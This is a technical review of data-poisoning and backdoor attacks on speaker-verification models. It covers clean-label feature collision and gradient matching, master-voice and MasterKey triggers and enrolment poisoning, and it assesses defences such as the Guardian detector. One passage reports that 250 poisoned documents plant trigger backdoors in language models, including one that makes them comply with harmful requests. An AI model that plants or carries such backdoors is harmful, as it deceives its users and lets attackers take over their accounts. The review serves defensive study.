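Here f is the last internal layer of the network, which does the same job as the embedding in a speaker model. The first term brings the picture's output from f close to the fish's. The second keeps the picture looking like the original dog, and β balances the two. A reviewer sees a dog and labels it as a dog. Training then shifts the boundary so that p falls on the dog side, and the fish falls there too because its output from f is almost the same.

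This attack succeeded in all 1,099 of Shafahi and colleagues' trials, in which the user trained only the last layer of a downloaded network. Each trial used a different target image and added one altered picture to 1,800 clean ones. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attack because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the altered one.

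Training all the layers made the attack much harder. The network changed its early layers until the altered picture was back among the normal pictures of its class, and the boundary stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues then used about 50 altered pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each, which raised the success rate to as much as 60%. Their attacker knew the exact weights of the network but not the training data. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, a 2019 follow-up, deals with attackers who don't have the victim's network. Lacking the network is a problem because different networks put the same image in different places.

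Developers usually train f itself when they train a speaker verification model, so the harder case usually applies. The easy case applies if a developer downloads a speaker network, freezes it and trains only a small layer on top.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found an attack that works when all layers start from random weights. Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. If the attacker could put the target t into the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would gradually teach the network the error. Since the attacker can't do that, the method alters a set of correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction:

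minimise 1 − cos( ∇loss(t, wrong label), Σ ∇loss(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) )

The Δᵢ are the alterations, each limited to a small change per pixel. When the developer trains on these images, the training also lowers the loss on the attacker's target. Geiping and colleagues proved that, for small enough steps, this continues as long as the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss stay roughly aligned. The attacker can arrange this alignment only for one trained copy of the network, but in Geiping and colleagues' experiments it also held while new networks trained.

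On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, altering 0.05% of the images made a newly trained network misclassify the target 80% of the time. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Preparing the images took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and the attacker needed only the altered images and a public pretrained network. When Geiping and colleagues tested both methods on a small image dataset, using an 18-layer network trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases and feature collision in 1.25%. Each of these averages is based on only ten target images.

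Two of the weaknesses they found matter for speech:

- **Random changes during training.** Developers commonly crop and flip images at random while training. This cut the attack's success from 100% to 32.5%, and it recovered to 91% once the attacker simulated the same changes. Speaker networks usually train on speech with added noise and artificial room echo, which an attacker would have to simulate too.
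- **Different network designs.** Images prepared on one design succeeded in 55% of cases against the same design, but in 7% against a very different one. Preparing them on a mixture of designs raised the lower figure to 35%.

A successful attack of this kind changes the answer for only one image. In speech, the equivalent would be the model assigning one recording to the wrong training speaker, which wouldn't give an attacker access to the account of someone outside the training data. NIST also describes *subpopulation* poisoning, which changes decisions for a group of similar inputs and needs more samples for larger groups. That may be a closer fit for verification, where an attacker wants the model to match every recording of one voice to the victim's.

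### How far clean-label attacks have come on speech

Most clean-label experiments on speech concern speech recognition, which turns speech into text. *VenoMave* (2020) is a targeted attack on systems that recognise spoken digits and short commands. It altered less than 0.17% of the training data and made the system misrecognise a chosen recording in over 80% of attempts. The vocabulary of those systems is small and fixed, so the attacker knows all the possible answers in advance, as in image classification. *GDBack* cites two clean-label backdoors from 2025, both also against speech recognition.

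There is little published research on feature collision or gradient matching in speaker verification. Kamel and colleagues searched five databases for studies of attacks on voice authentication published up to March 2026 and kept 86. Their summary of poisoning attacks has one entry for feature collision, which lists speech features as the target but cites Shafahi and colleagues, who experimented on images. The summary doesn't include gradient matching.

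The *GDBack* study relabels every altered recording and leaves clean-label poisoning with this kind of trigger to future research. A clean-label attack that opens a chosen stranger's account may exist, but it hasn't become a standard result that developers could use to estimate the risk.

This gap is worth filling because clean-label poisoning suits the people with the easiest access to the training data, such as the owner of a YouTube account included in VoxBlink2.

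### Recordings altered to be useless for training

Some people alter training data to protect themselves. A speaker who publishes recordings may not want companies to train on them, and "unlearnable" examples are an attempt to make the recordings worthless for that purpose. The speaker adds a faint change δ to the recordings, chosen to make the developer's training loss as small as possible:

choose δ to minimise [ the smallest Σ loss(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) that training can reach ]

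This works because a network learns from its errors. If the added sound alone is enough to predict the label, the loss on these recordings soon drops to almost nothing, leaving too little error for the network to learn the voice. In principle this is clean-label poisoning, used here to protect the speaker. *HiddenSpeaker* (2024) applies the idea to speaker verification with a simplified form of this minimisation, and is also designed to keep the change inaudible.

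The protection depends on the added sound surviving until training. Kamel and colleagues point out that preprocessing and random changes during training can let the model recover the voice, and both are standard for speech.

Unlearnable audio has a more basic limit in speaker verification. It may stop a company from benefiting from training on a person's recordings, but it doesn't make the person's voice unrecognisable. Verification models are built to recognise people they never heard in training, so a network trained on thousands of other voices will probably recognise this person once someone enrols a clean recording.

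Protective alterations are also a nuisance for developers, because if many speakers in a dataset used them, the model would have fewer unaltered voices to learn from. A filter that looks for unusual recordings might flag both protective and malicious alterations, and the developer couldn't tell from the audio which were which.

### A share of the data or a number of samples

Researchers usually state the size of an attack as a percentage of the training set. This implies that an attacker needs twice as many altered samples when the set doubles in size. If so, size alone would make large datasets safer.

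Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish to each training set. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase with 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. The effect was nearly as strong in the largest models as in the smallest, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

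They got a similar result with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and with one added during later fine-tuning that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did.

The two ways of counting give very different estimates for VoxCeleb2, which has 1.09 million utterances. The 15% that Guo and colleagues needed for reliable success is about 164,000 recordings, or all the recordings from nearly 22,000 average videos. A rate of 0.01% is 109 recordings, which could come from 15 videos. If 250 altered samples were enough for a speaker model, as they were for language models, an attacker would need about 33 videos, or three average accounts in VoxBlink2.

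The table converts the shares in earlier experiments into VoxCeleb2 recordings.

| Experiment | Altered samples | Share of training set | Same share of VoxCeleb2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, digits | 1 | 1% | about 10,800 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer only | 1 | 0.06% | about 600 |
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | over 500 | 0.05% | about 550 |
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 250 | 0.0035% | about 38 |
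| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 | 0.00016% | about 2 |

The last two rows describe the same attack with the same 250 documents. Converting those documents to a share of the training data gives an equivalent of 38 recordings or 2, depending on which model one starts from. This does not show that two recordings could plant a backdoor in a speaker model, and the discrepancy is a good reason to report the number of altered samples along with the percentage.

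The figure of 250 may not apply to speech. A rare phrase in a text is always the same sequence of characters, whereas a sound varies with the room, the microphone and the voice around it. The language models also had to learn only one fixed behaviour, but a speaker model would have to move the embeddings of many different voices towards someone who wasn't in the training data.

Existing audio experiments don't show whether an attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned recordings, because most vary the poison rate on a dataset of fixed size, so both rise together. In *GDBack*, the attack was weaker in several settings below 5% and consistently strong from 5% upwards. This doesn't show whether a dataset ten times larger would need ten times as many altered recordings. Other experiments have used larger shares. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*,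 Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) added a snippet of synthetic speech to recordings and relabelled them as angry. They set out to test poison rates from 10% to 100%, and even 10% of VoxCeleb2 would be 109,000 recordings.

High poison rates may also exaggerate the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned texts to succeed when many of them were in the same batch. They suspect that a model must train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps, and that a batch counts as only one step however many poisoned samples it contains. At a poison rate of 15%, a batch of 32 recordings contains almost five altered ones on average. If only 250 recordings in VoxCeleb2 were altered, nearly every one would be the only altered recording in its batch.

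Speaker models also train on the same recordings repeatedly. The models in *GDBack* trained on the whole dataset 30 times, so each altered recording could affect the weights 30 times. That might reduce the number of different altered recordings an attacker needs, though the network trains on each clean recording 30 times as well.

A backdoor can also fade with further training on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on text, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A developer who trains on VoxBlink2 and then VoxCeleb2, as Lin and colleagues did, might get some protection from this if only VoxBlink2 is poisoned. But relying on it would be unwise, since clean fine-tuning left the backdoor almost intact in the *GDBack* experiments.

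### Predictions for a speaker model

If the results from images and text carry over to speaker verification, experiments should find the following:

1. General damage shows up in the equal error rate on clean recordings, and takes a large share of the data. An attack that altered under 1% of VoxCeleb2 and doubled the error rate would contradict this.
2. A targeted attack raises the similarity between one chosen recording and the victim's voiceprint, and changes little else. To test it, researchers would train several models on the same poisoned data from different random starting weights, and enrol a victim who is absent from that data. If the similarity rose in only one of the models, the attack would be too unreliable to use.
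3. A backdoor with wrong labels pulls triggered speech towards the training speaker whose label the attacker used. The success rate should then be highest for victims who sound like that speaker and fall as the voices become less alike. Equal success against all victims would mean that the network had learned a different rule, such as one that makes triggered speech resemble everybody.
4. With the same trigger and the same number of altered recordings, a clean-label backdoor succeeds less often than one with wrong labels.
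5. The number of altered recordings matters more than their share. The test is to put the same 250 recordings into a tenth of VoxCeleb2, then half of it, then all of it. If the share is what matters, the attack will weaken as the dataset grows.
6. A speaker who makes their training recordings unlearnable is still easy to recognise after enrolling with clean speech. Their error rate should be about the same as that of people who were never in the training set.

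## Backdoors aimed at speakers the model has never heard

The victim of an attack on speaker verification usually enrols after training, so the training data has no label for them that a backdoor could target. The backdoor can only work if the model maps recordings containing the trigger close enough to the victim's voiceprint, which the attacker has never seen.

Few researchers have tried backdoors aimed at speakers the model has never heard. *GDBack* reviews about 25 earlier audio backdoors and lists only two as attacks on speaker verification. Published attempts report success rates from under 20% to 100%. Much of that spread probably comes from how close together each network places different people's voice embeddings, and from where the experimenters set the threshold for accepting a match.

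### Why one trigger for everyone tends to fail

The simplest attack is to add the same trigger to recordings of every training speaker and keep the labels, in the hope that the network will treat the trigger as evidence for any speaker. Zhai and colleagues tested this on two networks and two datasets. In three of the four tests, the model accepted the trigger for at most 2.5% of enrolments. In the fourth, it accepted the trigger for 99.5%, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, which makes the model close to useless for ordinary customers.

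The training loss, −S_y + log Σ exp(S_k), explains the failures. Suppose a recording that contains only the trigger appears equally often under the labels of all K speakers, and has a score S_k for each. If we ignore margins, its average loss is

−(1/K) Σ S_k + log Σ exp(S_k) ≥ log K

The loss reaches its minimum, log K, when all K scores are equal, whether they are high or low. Training therefore makes the trigger equally similar to every speaker, but that similarity may be low. If the speaker's own voice is still audible in the recording, the network can get a much lower loss by ignoring the trigger.

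Fortier and colleagues showed this levelling in an identification experiment that tied a single clicking sound to 20 target speakers at once. The model identified the speaker as one of the 20 targets in 99.8% of attempts, but as the intended target in only 5.08%, or about one in 20.

### One trigger for each group of similar voices

Zhai and colleagues divided the training speakers into 20 groups by vocal similarity and gave each group its own faint tone. The model then has to associate each tone with only a few dozen people, whose embeddings are already close together. A speaker who enrols later probably resembles one of the groups, so the attacker plays all 20 tones in turn.

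The attack poisoned 15% of the data in each group. The datasets were TIMIT, in which 630 Americans each read ten sentences, and a sample of 500 VoxCeleb speakers. The networks were x-vector and d-vector, two early designs. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate and then the equal error rate.

| Data and network | No poison | One shared trigger | 20 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
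| TIMIT, d-vector | 2.5% / 4.3% | 0.0% / 7.7% | 63.5% / 5.3% |
| TIMIT, x-vector | 0.0% / 3.1% | 0.0% / 4.0% | 47.3% / 4.0% |
| VoxCeleb, d-vector | 4.0% / 12.0% | 99.5% / 21.1% | 52.0% / 13.0% |
| VoxCeleb, x-vector | 0.8% / 11.3% | 2.5% / 19.7% | 45.0% / 15.7% |

The 20 triggers worked in all four tests and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in three of them. Using more groups raised the success rate without changing the equal error rate, while a higher poison rate raised both.

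More groups also mean more login attempts, which is the attack's main practical weakness. Guo and colleagues calculate that playing 40 six-second triggers would take four minutes. Even 20 would take two minutes, and most accounts would probably lock long before that.

### A single voice near the average

Guo and colleagues designed MasterKey to work in a single attempt of about three seconds. Its trigger is synthetic speech in a voice whose embedding lies as close as possible to the average embeddings of all the training speakers. The attacker mixes this speech into every speaker's recordings, labeled as that speaker.

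The poisoned labels pull the trigger towards many speakers, while training also pushes those speakers apart. The trigger also pulls each speaker's average towards itself, which reduces accuracy on normal speech. Its starting position therefore matters, because a voice that starts in the middle of the speakers has the least distance to move and shifts their averages least. Defenders can also look for the poison there.

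Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained networks on data in which the trigger made up 15% of each speaker's audio. They enrolled 310 new people and counted a success whenever the trigger's cosine similarity with a person's voiceprint exceeded 0.75. They repeated the fine-tuning with two losses, one that compares utterances with speaker averages and one that classifies speakers. Each cell again gives the success rate, then the equal error rate.

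| Network | Before poisoning | Poisoned, speaker-average loss | Poisoned, classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector | 0% / 4.75% | 100% / 5.67% | 100% / 10.6% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% / 9.37% | 87.5% / 8.46% | 100% / 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.68% / 6.37% | 78.3% / 8.7% | 75.5% / 9.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% / 7.83% | 72.4% / 6.8% | 74.1% / 9.1% |
| AERT | 0% / 11.3% | 77.8% / 7.5% | 72.1% / 16.6% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 64.1% / 5.56% | 79.6% / 9.63% | 70.7% / 12.4% |

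After poisoning, the attack succeeds 70.7% to 100% of the time. But the trigger already passed verification for 52.2% of people on the unpoisoned VGG-M and 64.1% on the unpoisoned ECAPA-TDNN. On ECAPA-TDNN, poisoning added only 15.5 percentage points with one loss and 6.6 with the other. The four networks where the trigger's success rate started at or near zero are much better evidence that the poison works.

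The classification loss more than doubled the equal error rate of two networks, which a developer would notice. Some of that increase may come from the fine-tuning itself, since the networks were compared with the original pretrained versions, not with copies fine-tuned on clean data.

Weaker poisoning affected the networks very differently. On d-vector, the attack's success rate fell to zero when the trigger made up less than 9% of the audio or when the attacker poisoned fewer than 75% of the speakers. At a poison rate of 1%, ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted the trigger for around 40% of people, up from 4.68% and 0% before poisoning. On VGG-M, the success rate fell as low as 43%, below the rate without poisoning, so its results under weak poisoning are weak evidence of poisoning's effect.

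The number of speakers in the poisoned dataset also mattered. Guo and colleagues poisoned sets of 100 to 500 TIMIT speakers, fine-tuned a network on each, then enrolled 921 people from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

| Speakers in the poisoned set | Enrolled people the trigger matched | Trigger's mean cosine with them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 of 921 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 245 of 921 | 0.71 |
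| 300 | 862 of 921 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 921 of 921 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 921 of 921 | 0.92 |

The attack also worked over a telephone call, with an average success rate above 60% across the six poisoned networks. The wording of the trigger made little difference. Five different sentences gave success rates between 98.4% and 100% on d-vector, and a model poisoned with one sentence also accepted other sentences in the same voice. Asking for a random phrase would therefore give little protection if the attacker can synthesise the phrase in time.

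Guo and colleagues also report reproducing the 20-trigger attack, with 63.5% success on TIMIT and 52.0% on LibriSpeech. These success rates and the accompanying equal error rates are identical to those Zhai and colleagues published for TIMIT and VoxCeleb, so it would be unwise to count them as an independent replication.

### Changing the training as well as the data

An attacker who controls the training can do more than one who only edits recordings. In *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) use the attacker's own voice as the trigger and train the network to match it with everyone. A Siamese network passes two recordings through identical copies of one network and compares the resulting embeddings, here by cosine similarity.

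One version of the attack kept the ordinary GE2E loss and replaced some speakers' utterances with the attacker's. It succeeded for 10.2% to 36.1% of enrolled people, depending on the dataset and how the attacker's recordings were chosen. The other version added a term to the loss that rewards similarity between the attacker's voice and every speaker's average, which raised the success rate to between 74.8% and 92.0%. The best results were 92.0% on TIMIT, with an equal error rate of 4.5% (4.3% without a backdoor), and 87.4% on 1,000 VoxCeleb speakers, with an equal error rate of 14.4% (12.0% without a backdoor).

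The gap between the versions fits the argument about the loss. Ordinary training makes the attacker's voice equally similar to everyone's, and the term added to the loss makes that similarity high. An attacker who can only alter training data can't add this term, so the lower figures are the better guide to data poisoning. Even the lower figures are generous, because Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of several recordings passes.

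The idea came from face recognition. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a system to accept one person's face as a match for anybody. When 1% of the training pairs were poisoned, one photograph of that person was accepted as a match for 56% to 79% of 5,749 enrolled people. With 3% poisoned, the range was 85% to 98%, and without poisoning it was less than 2%. Accuracy on normal pairs fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

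These rates are far higher than any the ordinary loss achieved on speech at such low doses, probably because of how the system is designed. Guo, Tondi and Barni's system feeds the differences between two faces' features into a few trained layers, which answer yes or no, instead of comparing the faces by cosine similarity. They froze the part that computes the features and trained only these last layers, so the whole backdoor is in those layers. A cosine score has no trainable part that could store a backdoor, so a voice can pass only if its embedding is close to the voiceprint. Voice products that add a trained scoring layer after the embedding lose this protection.

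### The test on VoxCeleb2

Fortier and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, on all of VoxCeleb2. Their clicking-sound triggers had a 97.49% success rate in identification at a poison rate of 0.85%. They also tried the method of using one trigger per group of similar voices and report, without giving figures, that it didn't succeed on a dataset of this size.

They then reduced each group to a single target, paired with one victim. When they reused their 20-trigger identification model, the attack's success rate stayed mostly below 20%. The cosine similarity between the targets and their closest victims was only 0.33 to 0.73.

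In a second experiment, the researchers first searched all possible pairs and built the attack around the 20 most similar, with similarities from 0.75 to 0.98. The attack now succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against several victims with a similarity above 0.80, but failed against others whose voices were just as similar. The equal error rate rose only from 2.38% to 2.55%, so the backdoor would be hard to notice in normal testing.

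Such an attacker must know the victim's voice before training and be lucky enough to find a training speaker who sounds almost the same. For most of the enrolled people, the closest of the 5,994 training speakers had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70. A similarity of 0.98 between two people's averages is so high that some of the closest pairs may be one person under two names.

A simple calculation shows why near-doubles matter. Suppose triggered recordings have a cosine of a with the target's average, and the target's average has a cosine of c with the victim's voiceprint. If the rest of the triggered embedding has nothing to do with the victim, the score at login is

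a · c

With a = 0.7, a victim at c = 0.5 gets a score of 0.35 and a victim at c = 0.9 gets 0.63. A trigger can therefore move speech most of the way to its target, which is easily enough for identification, and still fail to match a victim who sounds only roughly like the target.

### How many people one voice can match

MasterKey doesn't need a training speaker who sounds almost identical to the target, because its trigger is designed to fall near the center of all speakers' voice embeddings. Whether that center is close enough to any one speaker to be accepted as a match depends on how the embeddings are spread out.

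Let u₁ … u_K be the average embeddings of K speakers, each scaled to length 1, and suppose that every pair of them has the same cosine ρ. Let m be their mean. The dot product of m with any speaker u_k is the sum of one term equal to 1 (the speaker with themselves) and K − 1 terms equal to ρ, divided by K. The squared length of m has exactly the same value. Dividing the dot product by the length gives

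cos(m, u_k) = √( (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K )

In this model, one speaker's average scores ρ against another speaker's. With 1,000 speakers, the average voice scores 0.50 if ρ = 0.25, but only 0.03 if ρ = 0. Its score approaches √ρ as the number of speakers, K, grows. At ρ = 0.25, a typical stranger scores 0.25, so a threshold between 0.25 and 0.50 would reject the stranger but accept the average voice.

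No other voice can have a higher average cosine with the K speakers. For any embedding t of length 1, this average is the dot product of t and m, which can't exceed the length of m. This remains true when the pairs have different cosines, if ρ is their average. **One recording can therefore match a large group of people at threshold T only if the average cosine within that group is at least about T²**. A threshold of 0.50 requires an average of 0.25, and a threshold of 0.75 requires 0.56.

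Measured cosines between different speakers' embeddings are mostly low. Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026), in *VoxTubeS*, computed the average embeddings of 1,511 English speakers on YouTube with ECAPA-TDNN and found a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.07. Stan (2023), in *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures*, compared six public networks on 46 people reading the same Romanian sentences and found average cosines between recordings of different people of 0.107 to 0.195, depending on the network. The speakers' average embeddings would be somewhat closer together, because averaging removes the variation between one person's recordings.

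Embeddings from networks for other tasks can be much closer together. *The False Resonance* (2026) finds that random pairs of recordings have cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.98 in a network that represents emotion in speech, because all its embeddings share a large common component.

| Average cosine ρ between people | Best average cosine for one voice, K = 1,000 | Source of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | Perfectly separated speakers |
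| 0.07 | 0.27 | Zhang and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN |
| 0.107 to 0.195 | 0.33 to 0.44 | Stan, six speaker networks |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | Assumed |
| 0.56 | 0.75 | Needed to match everyone at T = 0.75 |
| 0.92 | 0.96 | *The False Resonance*, emotion network |

### Why the experiments disagree

In MasterKey, with 500 speakers in the poisoned set, the trigger had a mean cosine of 0.92 with the voiceprints of the 921 enrolled people. By the T² rule, those voiceprints must have had an average cosine of at least 0.85 with each other, so two chosen at random would typically be more similar than the threshold of 0.75 requires. An impostor's single recording would score lower than an averaged voiceprint, but many ordinary impostors would presumably still be accepted. The equal error rate wouldn't reveal this, because it is measured at its own threshold, which in such a model would be well above 0.75.

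The choice of threshold is a likely reason for the disagreement. Guo and colleagues used 0.75 for six networks that may scale their scores differently. Fortier and colleagues calibrated theirs on normal trials, so a trigger that succeeded in their experiment passed a threshold that impostors usually fail. In five of the six networks that Stan measured, even two recordings of the same person scored below 0.75 on average. A threshold of 0.75 would be strict for those networks and lax for one whose scores are compressed into a high range.

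Poisoning can't be the only cause of the compression, because the unpoisoned VGG-M and ECAPA-TDNN already accepted the trigger for more than half of the enrolled people. By the same rule, the people who matched must have had an average cosine of about 0.56 or more before any poisoning, several times the values reported by Zhang and colleagues and by Stan for networks of the same ECAPA-TDNN design. The equal error rate of 5.56% also suggests that this ECAPA-TDNN was unusual, since others reach about 0.8% on VoxCeleb1-O, which is harder speech than studio or audiobook recordings. Networks of the same design can evidently differ in geometry, because the training data, the loss and the processing of the output all affect it.

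Dataset size seems to matter mainly through its effect on the trained network. In a preliminary test by Guo and colleagues, a new speaker's closest match had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 among 100 public speakers and above 0.7 among 900. Fortier and colleagues found mostly 0.50 to 0.70 among the 5,994 speakers of VoxCeleb2. A larger pool alone should have produced closer matches, so their network must give different speakers less similar embeddings.

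The formula also suggests that large groups alone don't defeat an attack that uses one trigger per group. Dividing VoxCeleb2 into 20 groups puts about 300 speakers in each, compared with about 25 in the smaller VoxCeleb experiment. If the average cosine within a group is 0.3, the group's mean has a cosine of 0.57 with each of 25 members and 0.55 with each of 300. A better-trained network would weaken the attack much more than larger groups would, because the cosine within each group would be lower.

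Fortier and colleagues did not use too little poison either. They altered 16.63% of the training segments for their 20-trigger model, slightly more than the 15% in the other attacks. However, they spread the poison over 20 triggers and trained on the whole of VoxCeleb2, while Guo and colleagues put all of their poison into one voice and added it by fine-tuning on a few hundred speakers. Fine-tuning on a small poisoned set may well reshape the embeddings more easily than training on a large set with the same share of poison, but none of these experiments varies this factor alone.

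Even with a calibrated threshold, a single recording can match many people without any poisoning. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (Marras, Korus and colleagues, 2022) describes how to make such "master voices" by using the network's own gradients to alter a recording until it resembles as many of 1,000 speakers as possible. The altered recordings were then tested on 1,000 other speakers, with the threshold at a false acceptance rate of 1% and ten enrolment recordings per person. On average they matched 69% of women and 38% of men, compared with 2.4% and 0.4% for the original recordings. The network was VGGVox, which is from the same family as VGG-M and had an equal error rate of 6.9% on full recordings. Master voices should match fewer people on a network that separates speakers better, though they did transfer to some other networks.

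An average over the whole population can also hide crowded regions of the embedding space. In all six networks that Stan tested, women's voices were closer to each other than men's were, with average cosines of 0.151 to 0.272 for women and 0.129 to 0.226 for men. This fits the experiments by Marras and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded more often against women. For faces, *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that universal matches come from dense areas of the embedding space. But *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) found no significant vulnerability in the face systems it tested, and calculated that even the best master face could match only 12.5% of people in an ideal two-dimensional embedding space.

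Language can create crowded regions too. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025) reports higher similarity between different people who speak Mandarin, Japanese, Thai or Korean. A model that looks safe when tested on English-speaking celebrities may therefore be easier to fool with one average voice when its users speak Thai or Korean.

Developers can check for this on their own customers' voiceprints without knowing anything about the poison. If ρ is the average cosine between voiceprints, one voice could match a large share of them when √ρ is close to the threshold. A possible remedy is centring, which subtracts the overall mean from every embedding before computing the cosine. *The False Resonance* applies it to emotion embeddings. In the simplified model, centring leaves the average voice with no direction, and hence no similarity to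 anyone. Centring wouldn't stop a trigger tied to one group of similar voices, because that group's mean differs from the overall mean.

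## Poisoned enrolment recordings and voiceprint updates

An attacker can get into a particular account without changing the network. The account's voiceprint is usually the average of a few recordings the user sent over a phone line or the internet, so anyone who can replace some of them with their own recordings can move the voiceprint towards their own voice. This is much easier than training a trigger into the network and hoping that it matches a stranger's voiceprint.

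Researchers call this data poisoning too, since the system learns a user's voice from the enrolment recordings. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic) distinguishes poisoning the network from poisoning the template, the general term for a stored biometric reference such as a voiceprint. Studies of voice authentication often fail to separate the two. For example, *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who replaces a user's recordings before training, but its detector judges one account at a time, as a system would at enrolment. A high success rate against voiceprints is therefore little help in judging the danger from a poisoned copy of VoxCeleb2.

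### How one average can match two people

Suppose that half of the enrolment recordings come from the account's owner and half from the attacker. If their embeddings a and b have cosine ρ, the formula for the average voice of K speakers, with K = 2, gives both people the same score against the voiceprint v:

cos(a, v) = cos(b, v) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

Two completely unrelated voices (ρ = 0) each score 0.71 against their average.

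Real scores are lower, because one person's recordings also differ from each other. Let s be the cosine between two recordings of the same person and ρ the cosine between recordings of different people. If k of the n enrolment recordings are the attacker's, a new recording by the attacker scores

(k·s + (n − k)·ρ) / √( n + [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)]·s + 2k(n − k)·ρ )

The table uses n = 10, s = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, which roughly match Stan's measurements on public speaker networks.

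| Attacker's recordings out of ten | Attacker's score | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts both the owner and the attacker once the attacker has supplied four of the ten recordings. The owner's score drops, but not enough to cause a rejection, so the owner has no reason to complain.

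Averaging gives some protection, because one bad recording in ten barely helps the attacker. A system that instead compares each login with every stored recording and keeps the best score lacks this protection, so a single replaced recording would give the attacker a score of about 0.7.

### Replacing half of the enrolment recordings

Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, first looked at how commercial products enrol people. Amazon's Alexa asked for four phrases and Apple's Siri for three, and neither retrained its network during registration. They therefore designed an attack on the connection between the user and the service. An attacker who has broken into the user's home router, for instance, intercepts the recordings and replaces half of them.

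In the experiments, each new user enrolled with ten recordings, five of which came from the attacker. Li and colleagues also tested whether it would help to poison the network beforehand by putting the attacker's voice into the training set under the names of 5% or 10% of the training speakers. The users who enrolled later were not in the training set. The table shows how often the attacker could then log in.

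| Network | Training data | Test speakers | No training poison | 5% of speakers | 10% of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker | LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Deep Speaker | VoxCeleb2 | VoxCeleb1 | 93.7% | 95.3% | not tested |
| VGG | LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 88.5% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| VGG | VoxCeleb2 | VoxCeleb1 | 99.7% | 99.5% | not tested |

Nearly all of the attack's success comes from the replaced enrolment recordings. Poisoning the training data increased success a little on Deep Speaker but reduced it on VGG, by nine percentage points at the higher dose. Li and colleagues expected the attacker's voice to become a "master key" after appearing under many names, but ordinary training doesn't push the model towards this, which is also why one trigger shared by all speakers tends to fail.

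The paper doesn't report how often the system accepted the same attackers when they hadn't replaced anything, so some of these successes may be ordinary false acceptances. Given the numbers, false acceptances are unlikely to explain much of the result.

### How Guardian compares recordings

Each replaced recording is normal human speech, so nothing about it looks suspicious by itself. When Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings of normal and attacked accounts together, the two kinds were thoroughly mixed. What gives an attacked account away is that its recordings don't belong together. Their detector, Guardian, looks for this in four steps:

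1. It takes two embeddings of 512 numbers each from the same account, cuts them into rows of 32 and stacks the rows alternately, which gives a square of 32 by 32 numbers.
2. A small convolutional network, of the kind used on images, slides filters over the square. Because the rows alternate, each filter covers corresponding parts of both embeddings.
3. The network outputs a probability that the pair comes from an attacked account. With ten recordings, Guardian forms ten random pairs and gets ten probabilities.
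4. It finds the 11 accounts in its training data whose ten probabilities are most similar to these, and takes a majority vote among them.

Few accounts are attacked in any one dataset, so Li and colleagues trained several copies of Deep Speaker, each with different victims, and pooled the attacked accounts. This raised the ratio of attacked to normal accounts from 1:20 to 1:5. The next table shows results on LibriSpeech with 5% of accounts attacked, including results for versions of Guardian with one part removed.

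| Detector | Attacked accounts caught | Normal accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 75.4% | 46.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Fully connected network | 80.4% | 37.0% |
| Guardian with single embeddings | 35.0% | 32.1% |
| Guardian with one pair and no vote | 45.8% | 11.3% |
| Guardian without pooled accounts | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| Guardian, complete | 95.2% | 5.7% |

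Two of the simpler methods do little better than guessing, and the fully connected network does only somewhat better. All three receive single embeddings, so they have nothing to compare. Guardian does no better than guessing when it too receives single embeddings, so these results don't show that the task needs a convolutional network.

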